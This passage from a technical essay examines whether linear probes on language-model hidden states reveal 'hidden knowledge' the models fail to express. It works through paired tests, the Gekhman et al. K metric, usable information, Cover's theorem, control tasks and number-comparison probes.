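On the three tests of factual knowledge, the gap nearly disappears. It remains large on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which both include questions designed to mislead. On about half of the BBQ questions, the right option is that the answer cannot be determined. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that a bias toward definite answers leads the models to override what they encode. But the probes had also trained on labelled questions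 from the benchmark, where they could learn how often "undetermined" is right, information the model was not given. Scoring both by the same rule does not remove this advantage.

### A paired test

When the probe and the model answer the same items, the significance test should compare their results item by item. Here is an invented example with 200 items.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
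| **Probe right** | 120 | 24 |
| **Probe wrong** | 10 | 46 |

The probe is right on 144 items (72%) and the model on 130 (65%), so the gap is seven points. A test that treats these as two unrelated samples gives a standard error of 4.6 points and a p-value of 0.13, which looks like noise. But the 166 items on which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which is better. Only the 34 disagreements matter. If neither were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 34 tosses split 24 to 10 or more unevenly only 2.4% of the time. This is McNemar's test. The paired standard error of the gap is

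$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{24 + 10 - \frac{(24-10)^2}{200}} = 0.029$$

or 2.9 points, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 1 to 13 points.

Reporting all four counts also guards against a common way of exaggerating a probe's advantage, which is to report only how often it is right on items the model got wrong. Villuri and colleagues found that a probe was right on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 items that Qwen3-4B got wrong. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing would get about 41 of them right. The probe's accuracy over all 1,200 items was 95.0% and the model's was 93.2%, so the probe must also have been wrong on 30 items that the model got right. When the two disagreed, then, the probe was right 52 times and the model 30 times. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, assuming the items are independent, which they aren't quite.

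### A definition of hidden knowledge

Scoring the probe and the model's answers by the same rule is harder for open-ended questions, which come with no list of options. The most careful definition of knowledge so far is in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.), which measures how well a score derived from the model ranks right answers above wrong ones, rather than whether the model's one answer is right.

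Take a question $q$, a set $A$ of correct answers in all their phrasings ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function $S(q,a)$ uses the model to give each answer a number. Then

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the function ranks the right way round. $K$ for a fact is the average of $K_q$ over different phrasings of the question. Full knowledge, $K^*$, is 1 if $K = 1$ and 0 otherwise, so a single misranked pair is enough to lose it.

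$K_q$ is the AUROC for one question, except that ties count as zero. A score that only separated easy questions from hard ones could have a high AUROC pooled over many questions, but its $K$ would be zero. Like AUROC, $K$ does not depend on a cut-off.

A scoring function is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, and internal if it may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of $n$ facts if some internal function $T$ beats every external function in the set $\mathcal{E}$ of all of them:

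$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(T) \;>\; \max_{S \in \mathcal{E}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(S) + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is a margin that rules out insignificant differences.

### How Gekhman and colleagues measured it

The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each, taken from a dataset built on Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions ask who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. All four types of question have many possible answers, so guessing rarely works.

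For each question they took the greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. New answers were rare by the end of sampling. For Mistral on the author questions, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability covered. If the dataset's own answer was missing, as it was for 64% of questions, they added it. A larger model then judged whether each candidate was correct. They checked 1,080 of its labels by hand and estimate that 91% to 100% of the answers it marked correct were correct, depending on the question type.

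They compared a linear probe with three external scores:

- The probability of the answer, $P(a \mid q) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$, which multiplies the probabilities of its tokens.
- The same probability normalised for length, $P(a \mid q)^{1/n}$ for an answer of $n$ tokens, so that long answers don't lose simply for being long.
- P(True), for which they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of "correct" over "incorrect".

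They give one question in full: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
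| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K = 3/8$. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" the same score as "BMW Group", so that pair doesn't count as correct. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly and gets a perfect score, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers. But it gives every answer less than 0.5. Used as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier with a threshold of 0.5, it would have rejected all six answers, including the two correct ones.

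### What they found

The probe's average $K$ was higher than that of the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. For each combination, the questions were randomly divided into 50 groups of about nine, and a paired t-test compared the two averages across the groups. All 12 differences were significant at the 5% level.

The average gap was 40% in relative terms (an increase in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a gap of 40%). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B and 200 samples per question, it was 12.5%. Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as Llama but a similar gap, so it is hard to tell from four models whether size affects the gap.

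P(True) was the best external score everywhere. For Llama, the gap was small mainly because of P(True), since the probe's lead over the other two scores was much larger. So the models were better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, and part of what might look like hidden knowledge appears when someone asks the model to check an answer.

The most surprising result concerns correct answers that the model never produced. On 56% of questions all 1,000 samples were wrong, yet on 9% of questions the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one. Counting only cases where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, the share was 7.2%. These answers are rare rather than impossible, although the difference is small for anyone using the model. A model that gives an answer a probability of one in a thousand still has a 37% chance of not producing it in 1,000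 samples.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the model's 1,000 sampled answers. The probe's choice was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding, 22.0% for a majority vote and 22.3% for the most probable sample. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. When they added the correct answers missing from the samples, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time, so a good part of the possible improvement is out of reach because the model doesn't produce those answers.

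The gain is modest and isn't proportional to the gap in $K$. Gemma had by far the largest gap, but selection by the probe improved its accuracy by only one point over greedy decoding. Llama, with a quarter of Gemma's gap, gained 3.3 points. An appendix explains how a model can have a higher $K$ but a worse top choice. Suppose one model ranks two correct answers first and last, with three wrong ones between them, and another ranks the correct ones second and third. The second model has the higher $K$ (4/6 rather than 3/6), but it picks a wrong answer while the first picks a correct one. The comparison of selectors also leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show that the probe selects better than the model's own checking would.

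### Three scores in place of every external one

The definition requires the probe to beat every external function, but the experiment tests only three. The measured gap is not a bound in either direction, because a better internal score could only widen it and a better external score could only narrow it. Gekhman and colleagues call it a lower bound, citing only the effect of a better internal score. The external scores matter too, since Llama's gap would have looked far bigger without P(True).

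They did ask the models to state their confidence as a number, but this worked badly. They used one phrasing of each question and did not try to optimise the prompt for producing answers. Other prompts, worked examples or an average over several phrasings of the P(True) question would also count as external.

$K$ can also penalize the two probability scores when a correct answer is phrased in an unlikely way. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 99.9% of the time, and gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.0005 and "the city of Paris" 0.0001. It is almost always right, but it ranks "Lyon" above "the city of Paris", which is one of the two pairs, so $K$ is 0.5 and $K^*$ is 0. This mostly doesn't affect the reported gaps, because they use the best external score, and P(True) judges each phrasing separately.

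Later work makes it more likely that some missing external score would do better. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked at the probabilities that models give to possible output tokens and found that correct answers often sit among the likely candidates even when the model gives a wrong answer or says that it is unsure. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that letting a model reason before it answers a simple factual question can bring out correct answers that it otherwise practically never reaches. There is no logical problem to solve in such questions. Part of the explanation is that the model writes down related facts, which help it to retrieve the one it needs. (If it invents those facts, a wrong answer becomes more likely.)

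In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) apply this idea directly to hidden knowledge. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' outputs. By their definition, a model "encodes" a fact if, after reading the passage that leads up to a missing name, it can supply the name in more than half of its gradable attempts. It "knows" the fact if it can also answer four differently worded questions, two of which run in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know.

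Calderon and colleagues conclude that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only from hidden states. This seems likely, but it is not yet a refutation. The facts and models differ from those in the original study, and nobody has checked whether a better context brings out the answers that Gemma or Mistral failed to produce in 1,000 samples. Until someone does, the safest description of the 9% is that these models did not give the answers to that prompt, since the evidence doesn't show that they cannot give them.

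Villuri and colleagues, who mention the 40% figure when discussing earlier work, go further and argue that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their evidence, which a later section examines, comes mainly from yes-or-no logic problems. They also object that simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, can predict correctness as well as a probe does. This objection is weaker for Gekhman and colleagues' study, because the candidate answers there are mostly short names, whereas Villuri and colleagues' models failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

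### A trained probe against untrained scores

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, and the external scores learned from none. This gives the probe two possible advantages. The first is that it might have picked up facts in training that help on the test questions. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, books and companies in the two sets apart. They also tested for this advantage by training classifiers on the text alone, with Qwen3-32B as the model. The classifiers were logistic regressions and larger neural networks, given either word frequencies or averaged input embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer runs). The probe scored 64.0% on a balanced test, where chance is 50%. The classifiers scored between 49.1% and 50.9%, so the training facts were of no use by themselves.

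The other advantage is that the probe learns from training how to weigh the evidence. The appendices don't address this. If two external scores each rank 70% of pairs correctly, make independent errors, and are normally distributed with the same spread, their sum ranks 77% correctly. That is a relative improvement of 10% without any access to hidden states, not far below the gaps for Llama and Qwen. Real scores make overlapping errors, so combining them would help less. Still, the fair comparison for a trained probe is a trained combination of external scores, fitted to the same 2,000 questions. Such a combination seems unlikely to close a gap of 57%, but it might close one of 12.5%.

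### The added correct answer

When the model never sampled a correct answer, the correct candidate comes from Wikidata and the incorrect candidates all come from the model. A probe that could tell the two sources apart might rank the correct answer first without detecting whether it is correct.

Luck is a poor explanation, because the marriage questions averaged more than 200 candidates each and a random score would rarely put the right one on top. A probe that had learned to prefer probable answers would tend to rank the added answer lower. The wording of the answers is a more plausible explanation. Every correct training example exactly matched the dataset's form of the name, but the wrong examples didn't have to. The probe could therefore have learned to favour names written the way Wikidata writes them, as the added answer always is. However, the text-only classifiers failed, which is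 evidence against any very simple cue of this kind.

An appendix reports how adding the answer changes the scores. $K$ rises for both the model's own probability and the probe, but in 97% of those cases the model had produced no correct answer, so $K$ started at zero by convention and could hardly fall. $K^*$ is more informative, and it never rises for the probability score but always rises for the probe. The added answer therefore affects the two scores differently, but the appendix doesn't vary where the answer came from.

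A direct test would also include wrong answers from Wikidata, such as another bus manufacturer for the Volvo B58. Gekhman and colleagues avoided random wrong answers because most are too easy to reject, but easy ones would help here. If the probe ranked an obviously wrong manufacturer above "BMW" about as often as it ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", the probe would be responding to the source of the name.

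## Checking whether the probe works out the answer itself

A probe can be more accurate than the network's own answers in two ways. It can read an answer that the network has computed, or it can compute the answer itself from other information in the hidden state, such as the two numbers in a question about which is larger. Scoring the probe and the network by the same rule doesn't distinguish these cases, because the probe's answers are equally good in both.

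### The information-theoretic objection

Some researchers deny that there is anything to separate. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating the mutual information between a hidden state $R$ and the property $T$ that the probe predicts:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ before seeing the hidden state $R$, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" half the time, $H(T)$ is 1 bit, so a hidden state that determines the answer contains 1 bit of information about it.

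Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's average log loss on new items is an upper bound on it. If a probe's loss on balanced yes-or-no questions is 0.3 bits per item, the hidden states carry at least 0.7 bits of information about each answer. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy.

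The trouble is that the true value of $I(T;R)$, the mutual information between the answer $T$ and the hidden states $R$, is known in advance. A network computes its hidden states from the text $S$, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more information about the answer than the text does. They also contain no less, because the text can in principle be recovered from them. There are only countably many texts but uncountably many vectors, so two texts will almost never produce the same hidden states (ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic). Therefore $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$. If the text determines the answer, every network that gives different texts different hidden states "encodes" the answer completely, however badly it performs.

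Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show that this definition leaves out how easy the information is to extract. They trained deep networks as probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from the hidden states of BERT, a 2018 language model, and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's hidden state determines which word it belongs to, so it cannot contain less information than the fixed vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimated information was lower for BERT. In Finnish, 0.25 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.19 with fastText. BERT's hidden states contained the missing information, but the probes could not learn to extract it from the training data they had. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study ease of extraction, and that nobody had yet defined it well, with one possible exception.

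### Usable information

The exception is Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that someone is able to use:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

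$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest that any can reach without seeing $X$. The difference is the usable information, which equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. When $X$ is a hidden state and $\mathcal{V}$ contains only logistic regressions, it measures how much information about $Y$ a linear probe can extract from that state.

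Xu and colleagues use encryption to explain the difference between mutual information and usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message. A reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing about the plans. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though, by the data processing inequality, processing a message can't increase its mutual information with the plans.

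A layer of a network can increase the information a linear probe can use without adding information about the answer. For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the answer is "yes" when they differ. The two entries determine the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither entry alone helps predict the answer, and the best a logistic regression can do is give every item a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer adds the product of the two entries as a third entry, a linear probe can read the answer from the product alone, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

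Usable information is also easier to measure. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a limited family of probes, the error of an estimate from $n$ items typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and is larger for richer families. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the amount of training data instead of the family of probes. Processing can increase the information under its definition too.

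With this repair, "the hidden state encodes the answer" becomes a claim about both a hidden state and a family of probes. One reason to choose linear probes is that the network's readout is linear and each attention module and MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a later part of the network could pick up in one step whatever a linear probe can read. But a linear probe also does some computation, a weighted sum and a cut-off, so finding usable information doesn't show whether the network or the probe did the last step in working out the answer.

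### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

The mathematician Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many different labellings a flat boundary can produce. Take $n$ items, each an $N$-dimensional vector, and suppose that they are in general position, which means that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are $2^n$ ways to label them yes or no. A flat boundary through the origin can produce

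$$C(n,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

of these. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one item at a time. Take a labelling of the first $n$ items that some boundary produces. If such a boundary can also pass exactly through the new item, tilting it slightly puts the new item on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing a boundary through a given point costs it one dimension, so the first situation arises for $C(n, N-1)$ of the old labellings. Hence $C(n+1,N) = C(n,N) + C(n,N-1)$, and repeating this step gives the formula.

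A probe's offset $b$ counts as one more dimension, because it acts like a weight on an extra entry that is always 1. The four possible hidden states in the example above are the corners of a square, so $n = 4$ and $N = 3$, and the formula gives $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. The other two are "yes when the entries differ" and its reverse.

With 2,000 items and 4,096-dimensional hidden states, the size in Mistral-7B, the sum includes every binomial coefficient from $\binom{1999}{0}$ to $\binom{1999}{1999}$, and these add up to $2^{1999}$. So $C = 2^{2000}$, which is the number of possible labellings. A linear probe can therefore fit any set of labels on these items perfectly, including random ones. With the probe's offset included, this holds for up to 4,097 items.

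With more items, the share of labellings that the probe can fit equals the chance that $n-1$ coin tosses produce fewer than $N$ heads. The share therefore falls sharply, reaching one half when there are about twice as many items as dimensions. For this probe, it is 98% at 8,000 items and 0.05% at 8,500.

Real hidden states may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails for data with low-dimensional structure, and show that the threshold then depends on the number of dimensions the data span. If all 2,000 hidden states lay in a 300-dimensional subspace, the threshold would be about 600 items, and the probe could fit almost none of the possible labellings. But a probe without a penalty on its weights can use even slight variation in the other directions.

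Training accuracy is uninformative because a probe with enough capacity can fit even random labels. Held-out accuracy doesn't have this problem. If the labels are coin tosses, a new item's label is independent of its hidden state and of the probe's training data, so any rule is right half the time on average, however large the probe's capacity for fitting labels.

Memorising training labels can raise a probe's test accuracy if each label belongs to a word or a person and the same words or people appear in both the training and test sets. If half of the test items involve words or people from the training set, and the probe guesses the rest with 50% accuracy, memorising alone could reach $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%$.

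### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test of whether a probe works out the answer itself. They trained probes on the representations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word in a sentence should have. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it every time the word occurred, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb throughout. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorise which tag goes with each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

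| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so the small gain on the real tags could easily come from memorising words. Dropout, then the usual way to limit such probes, hardly helped, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did.

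The linear probe's 71.2% is also surprisingly high, given that it had about 46,000 weights and about 950,000 training words. Repeated words share a label, so the probe had far fewer pairs to memorise than there were training words. If every occurrence had had its own random label, the probe could not have done nearly so well.

The control task measures how much a probe memorises when it has nothing better to learn. The probe may memorise much less on the real task, so selectivity doesn't show how much of its accuracy comes from the network. Pimentel and colleagues add that the ideal solution to the control task is a look-up table, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for any other word. Choosing the most selective probe therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, which is also part of how people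 learn words.

Control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. For factual questions, the natural version would give each person or book a random label. But Gekhman and colleagues allowed no subject or object to appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe would score 50% on that control task. Its selectivity would be its accuracy on the real task minus 50 percentage points, and the control would add nothing to what the split already ensures. A control task is more useful when the same few answers recur throughout a dataset and the researcher can't divide them between the training and test sets.

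Other studies shuffle the labels of individual items and retrain the probe. This tests whether the probe's accuracy could be luck, but not whether the probe has memorised each word's label, because shuffling breaks the link between a word and its label. Retraining matters because a fixed probe can raise more false alarms. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to look for signs that a model had seen test questions in training. When there was nothing to find, a method that resampled the items without retraining the probe raised a false alarm up to 9% of the time. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels kept the rate at 2%.

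### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. If so, a probe's control accuracy should be the same whichever network supplies the hidden states. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting* and found that accuracy differed between networks. A linear probe scored 48.8% on the control task with the trained network and 35.8% with a network that had random weights. For a probe with a hidden layer, the scores were 69.6% and 45.7%.

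A probe must recognise a word to give it its memorised label, and recognition is easier from some hidden states than from others. Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, and they suggest that this is because word identity is easier to read from the first. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the probe is too powerful, or only that the hidden states represent individual words clearly. No particular value of selectivity separates trustworthy probes from untrustworthy ones.

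### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a probe's accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the hidden states. If both had the same probe, sending a label would take $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to that label. But the receiver starts without a probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey one.

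In their "online" version, the sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels at full price. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels are left. For $K$ classes and $n$ labels, with blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S = n$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

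where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items. In this invented example there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two networks, A and B.

| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 600 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Total bits** | | **410** | **680** |

Probes trained on all 1,000 items might reach the same accuracy for both networks. The code is shorter for A because the probe needs fewer examples to find the pattern there. (An overconfident probe can also cost more than 1 bit per label, which makes the code longer than if there were no probe.)

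Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, which don't yet include context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Code length ranked the tasks correctly, with 267,000 bits for the random tags and 163,000 for the real ones. On the first layer, the probe's accuracy was 91.9% on the random tags and 97.5% on the real ones, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits (470,000 against 85,000). Voita and Titov also tried ten different probe settings on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten, but code length was never shorter for them.

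Code length can't replace accuracy in measuring the gap between a probe and the network's own answers, because producing those answers requires no training on the probe's labels. It can show whether the probe needed a complex rule or many labelled examples to reach its accuracy. But a probe can also work out part of the answer itself with a very simple rule. For example, a probe needs only two weights to subtract one number from another. This rule works on numbers the probe has never seen, and it would also pass a control task and a strict split.

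### Comparing two numbers

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" One number in each pair was in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation. (The models made no mistakes when both were in the same notation.) The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the question, trained on 8,000 pairs and tested on 1,600 others. The last column gives the accuracy of the models' answers after the models themselves were fine-tuned (trained further) on the same 8,000 pairs.

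| Model | Behavioural accuracy | Probe accuracy | Behavioural accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

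The average gap before fine-tuning is 39 percentage points, one of the largest in this literature. Some of it comes from the prompt, which contained one solved example. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number regardless of the values, and the example's answer was also the second number. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2 always answered with the first. More examples helped every model, but adding more than about five made little further difference.

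After fine-tuning, the average gap is about 5 points, and Llama-3.1's answers are more accurate than its probe. This test is fairer because the probes and the models have now learned from the same labels. But it doesn't show what the models could do before fine-tuning, which may have connected an existing comparison to the output or taught the models to make one.

#### How the probe could do the subtraction

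Suppose that the hidden state at the end of the question represents the sizes of the two numbers $a$ and $b$ along two different directions $u$ and $v$, with everything else in $r$:

$$h = (\log_2 a)\,u + (\log_2 b)\,v + r$$

Training can find weights with $w \cdot u = 1$, $w \cdot v = -1$ and $w \cdot r$ close to zero. Then

$$w \cdot h \approx \log_2 a - \log_2 b = \log_2 (a/b)$$

which is positive exactly when $a$ is larger. For 5.7 × 10² and 580, the score is 9.155 − 9.180 = −0.025, so the probe correctly chooses 580. The network in this example represents two sizes and never compares them. The probe makes the comparison.

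The study shows that the models represent sizes in roughly this way. A linear regression on the hidden state at a number's last token recovered the number with a median error of 2.3% in Mistral-7B, although the error was 19% for numbers in scientific papers. That regression reads the hidden state at the number, while the comparison probe reads the one at the end of the question. For the comparison probe to work, the network must at least bring both sizes to that position and store them along different directions, but it need not compare them. If it stored them along the same direction, the hidden state would contain only their sum, and no linear probe could tell which was larger.

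#### What the study does about it

Yuchi and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as the two numbers get closer. If the comparison probe only subtracts sizes, it should fail when the decoded sizes are too imprecise to tell the numbers apart. When the researchers decoded each number separately and compared the results, accuracy fell once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other, and was no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%. The comparison probe was generally more accurate, and much more accurate on close pairs in four of the seven models.

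The sizes could still be represented more precisely at the end of the question than at the numbers, so the researchers also trained a regression there to predict $\log_2(a/b)$ directly. It did better than comparing two separately decoded sizes. It did about as well as the comparison probe in three models, but worse on close pairs in the other four. They conclude that these four models presumably make the comparison internally.

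For the three models where the two methods match, the probe could produce the result by doing the subtraction itself. A gap of 30 or 40 points in these models shows that they represent both numbers well, but it may not show anything more.

The evidence for the other four is suggestive. The regression minimises squared error over all pairs, including those far apart, whereas most of logistic regression's loss comes from pairs near the boundary, because pairs it classifies correctly and confidently add almost nothing. If a model represents size along a slightly curved path, logistic regression could fit the close pairs better while still only subtracting.

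The overall accuracies are less informative than the results on close pairs. The researchers generated the pairs separately for each length from two to nine digits, so the two numbers in a pair seem to have the same length. If all first digits from 1 to 9 are equally likely, the first digits differ in eight pairs out of nine, and a probe that compared only those digits and guessed on ties would be right 94.4% of the time. The two least accurate probes, for OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1, had about that accuracy.

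Comparison probes also become accurate in later layers than size probes. We would expect this if the network first represents the numbers and then compares them, but the network also needs several layers just to bring both sizes to the end of the question, which could also explain the delay.

A sharper test would train a second probe on a question the model was not asked, such as whether $a$ is more than twice $b$. A probe that subtracts base-2 logarithms can answer this just as well by moving its cut-off from 0 to 1. A network asked only which number is larger has no obvious reason to work out whether $a$ is more than twice $b$. If the second probe is as accurate near a ratio of two as the original probe is near a ratio of one, the probes' subtraction explains both results. If the second probe is much less accurate, the network has probably made the original comparison itself. Yuchi and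 colleagues did not run this test.

Another check could use conditional usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as a measure of what a predictor can use in a hidden state beyond some other variable. If that variable is the two decoded sizes, any remaining information about which number is larger would be hard to attribute to the probe subtracting one size from the other. The study's comparisons on close pairs are an informal version of this check.

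### Which answers a weighted sum can produce

The same problem arises whenever a linear probe could get the answer by adding up features the network represents and applying a cut-off. This includes comparisons, as well as questions about whether two conditions both hold, whether at least one does, or whether most of a list of considerations favour "yes". For instance, a probe for whether a patient's case is urgent could add up the symptoms the network has recognised, even if the network never judged whether the case was urgent.

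With two yes-or-no features, a linear probe can compute 14 of the 16 possible rules, as in the example of the square. With three features it can compute 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536. (Cover's formula gives 128 for three features, which is too high because four corners of a cube lie on each face, so the corners are not in general position.) When the answer depends on how features combine, such as whether two things are the same or different, a linear probe's success is therefore better evidence that the network has combined them. But layers with random weights can also combine features to some extent, so a comparison with an untrained network is still necessary.

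A probe is less likely to work out the answer itself when the question is about a stored fact. A weighted sum can compare two sizes, but it can't learn who wrote a novel from labelled examples about other novels by other people. This objection therefore applies much less to Gekhman and colleagues' results than to the results on numbers, even though they found smaller gaps between the probe's accuracy and the network's.

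## Comparing with untrained networks, plain text and other models

Random guessing is right about half the time on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, so researchers often compare a probe's accuracy with 50%. Accuracy above 50% shows that the hidden states contain something related to the answer. It doesn't show that the network learned this information, because a probe can also beat 50% on the hidden states of a network with random weights. A classifier that uses only simple features of the text, such as its length, may be just as accurate, and so may a probe on a different model's hidden states.

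### What a random layer can do

In an example from the previous section, the answer depended on whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 or −1, differ. This is the logical operation "exclusive or" (XOR), and the product $x_1x_2$ gives the answer because it is −1 when the inputs differ and 1 when they are the same. No linear rule $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ can have the same sign as the product for all four input pairs. The rule would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where its values add up to $2b$, and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where its values also add up to $2b$. Then $2b$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

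Now add a layer with two units, each of which applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, a common choice in neural networks.

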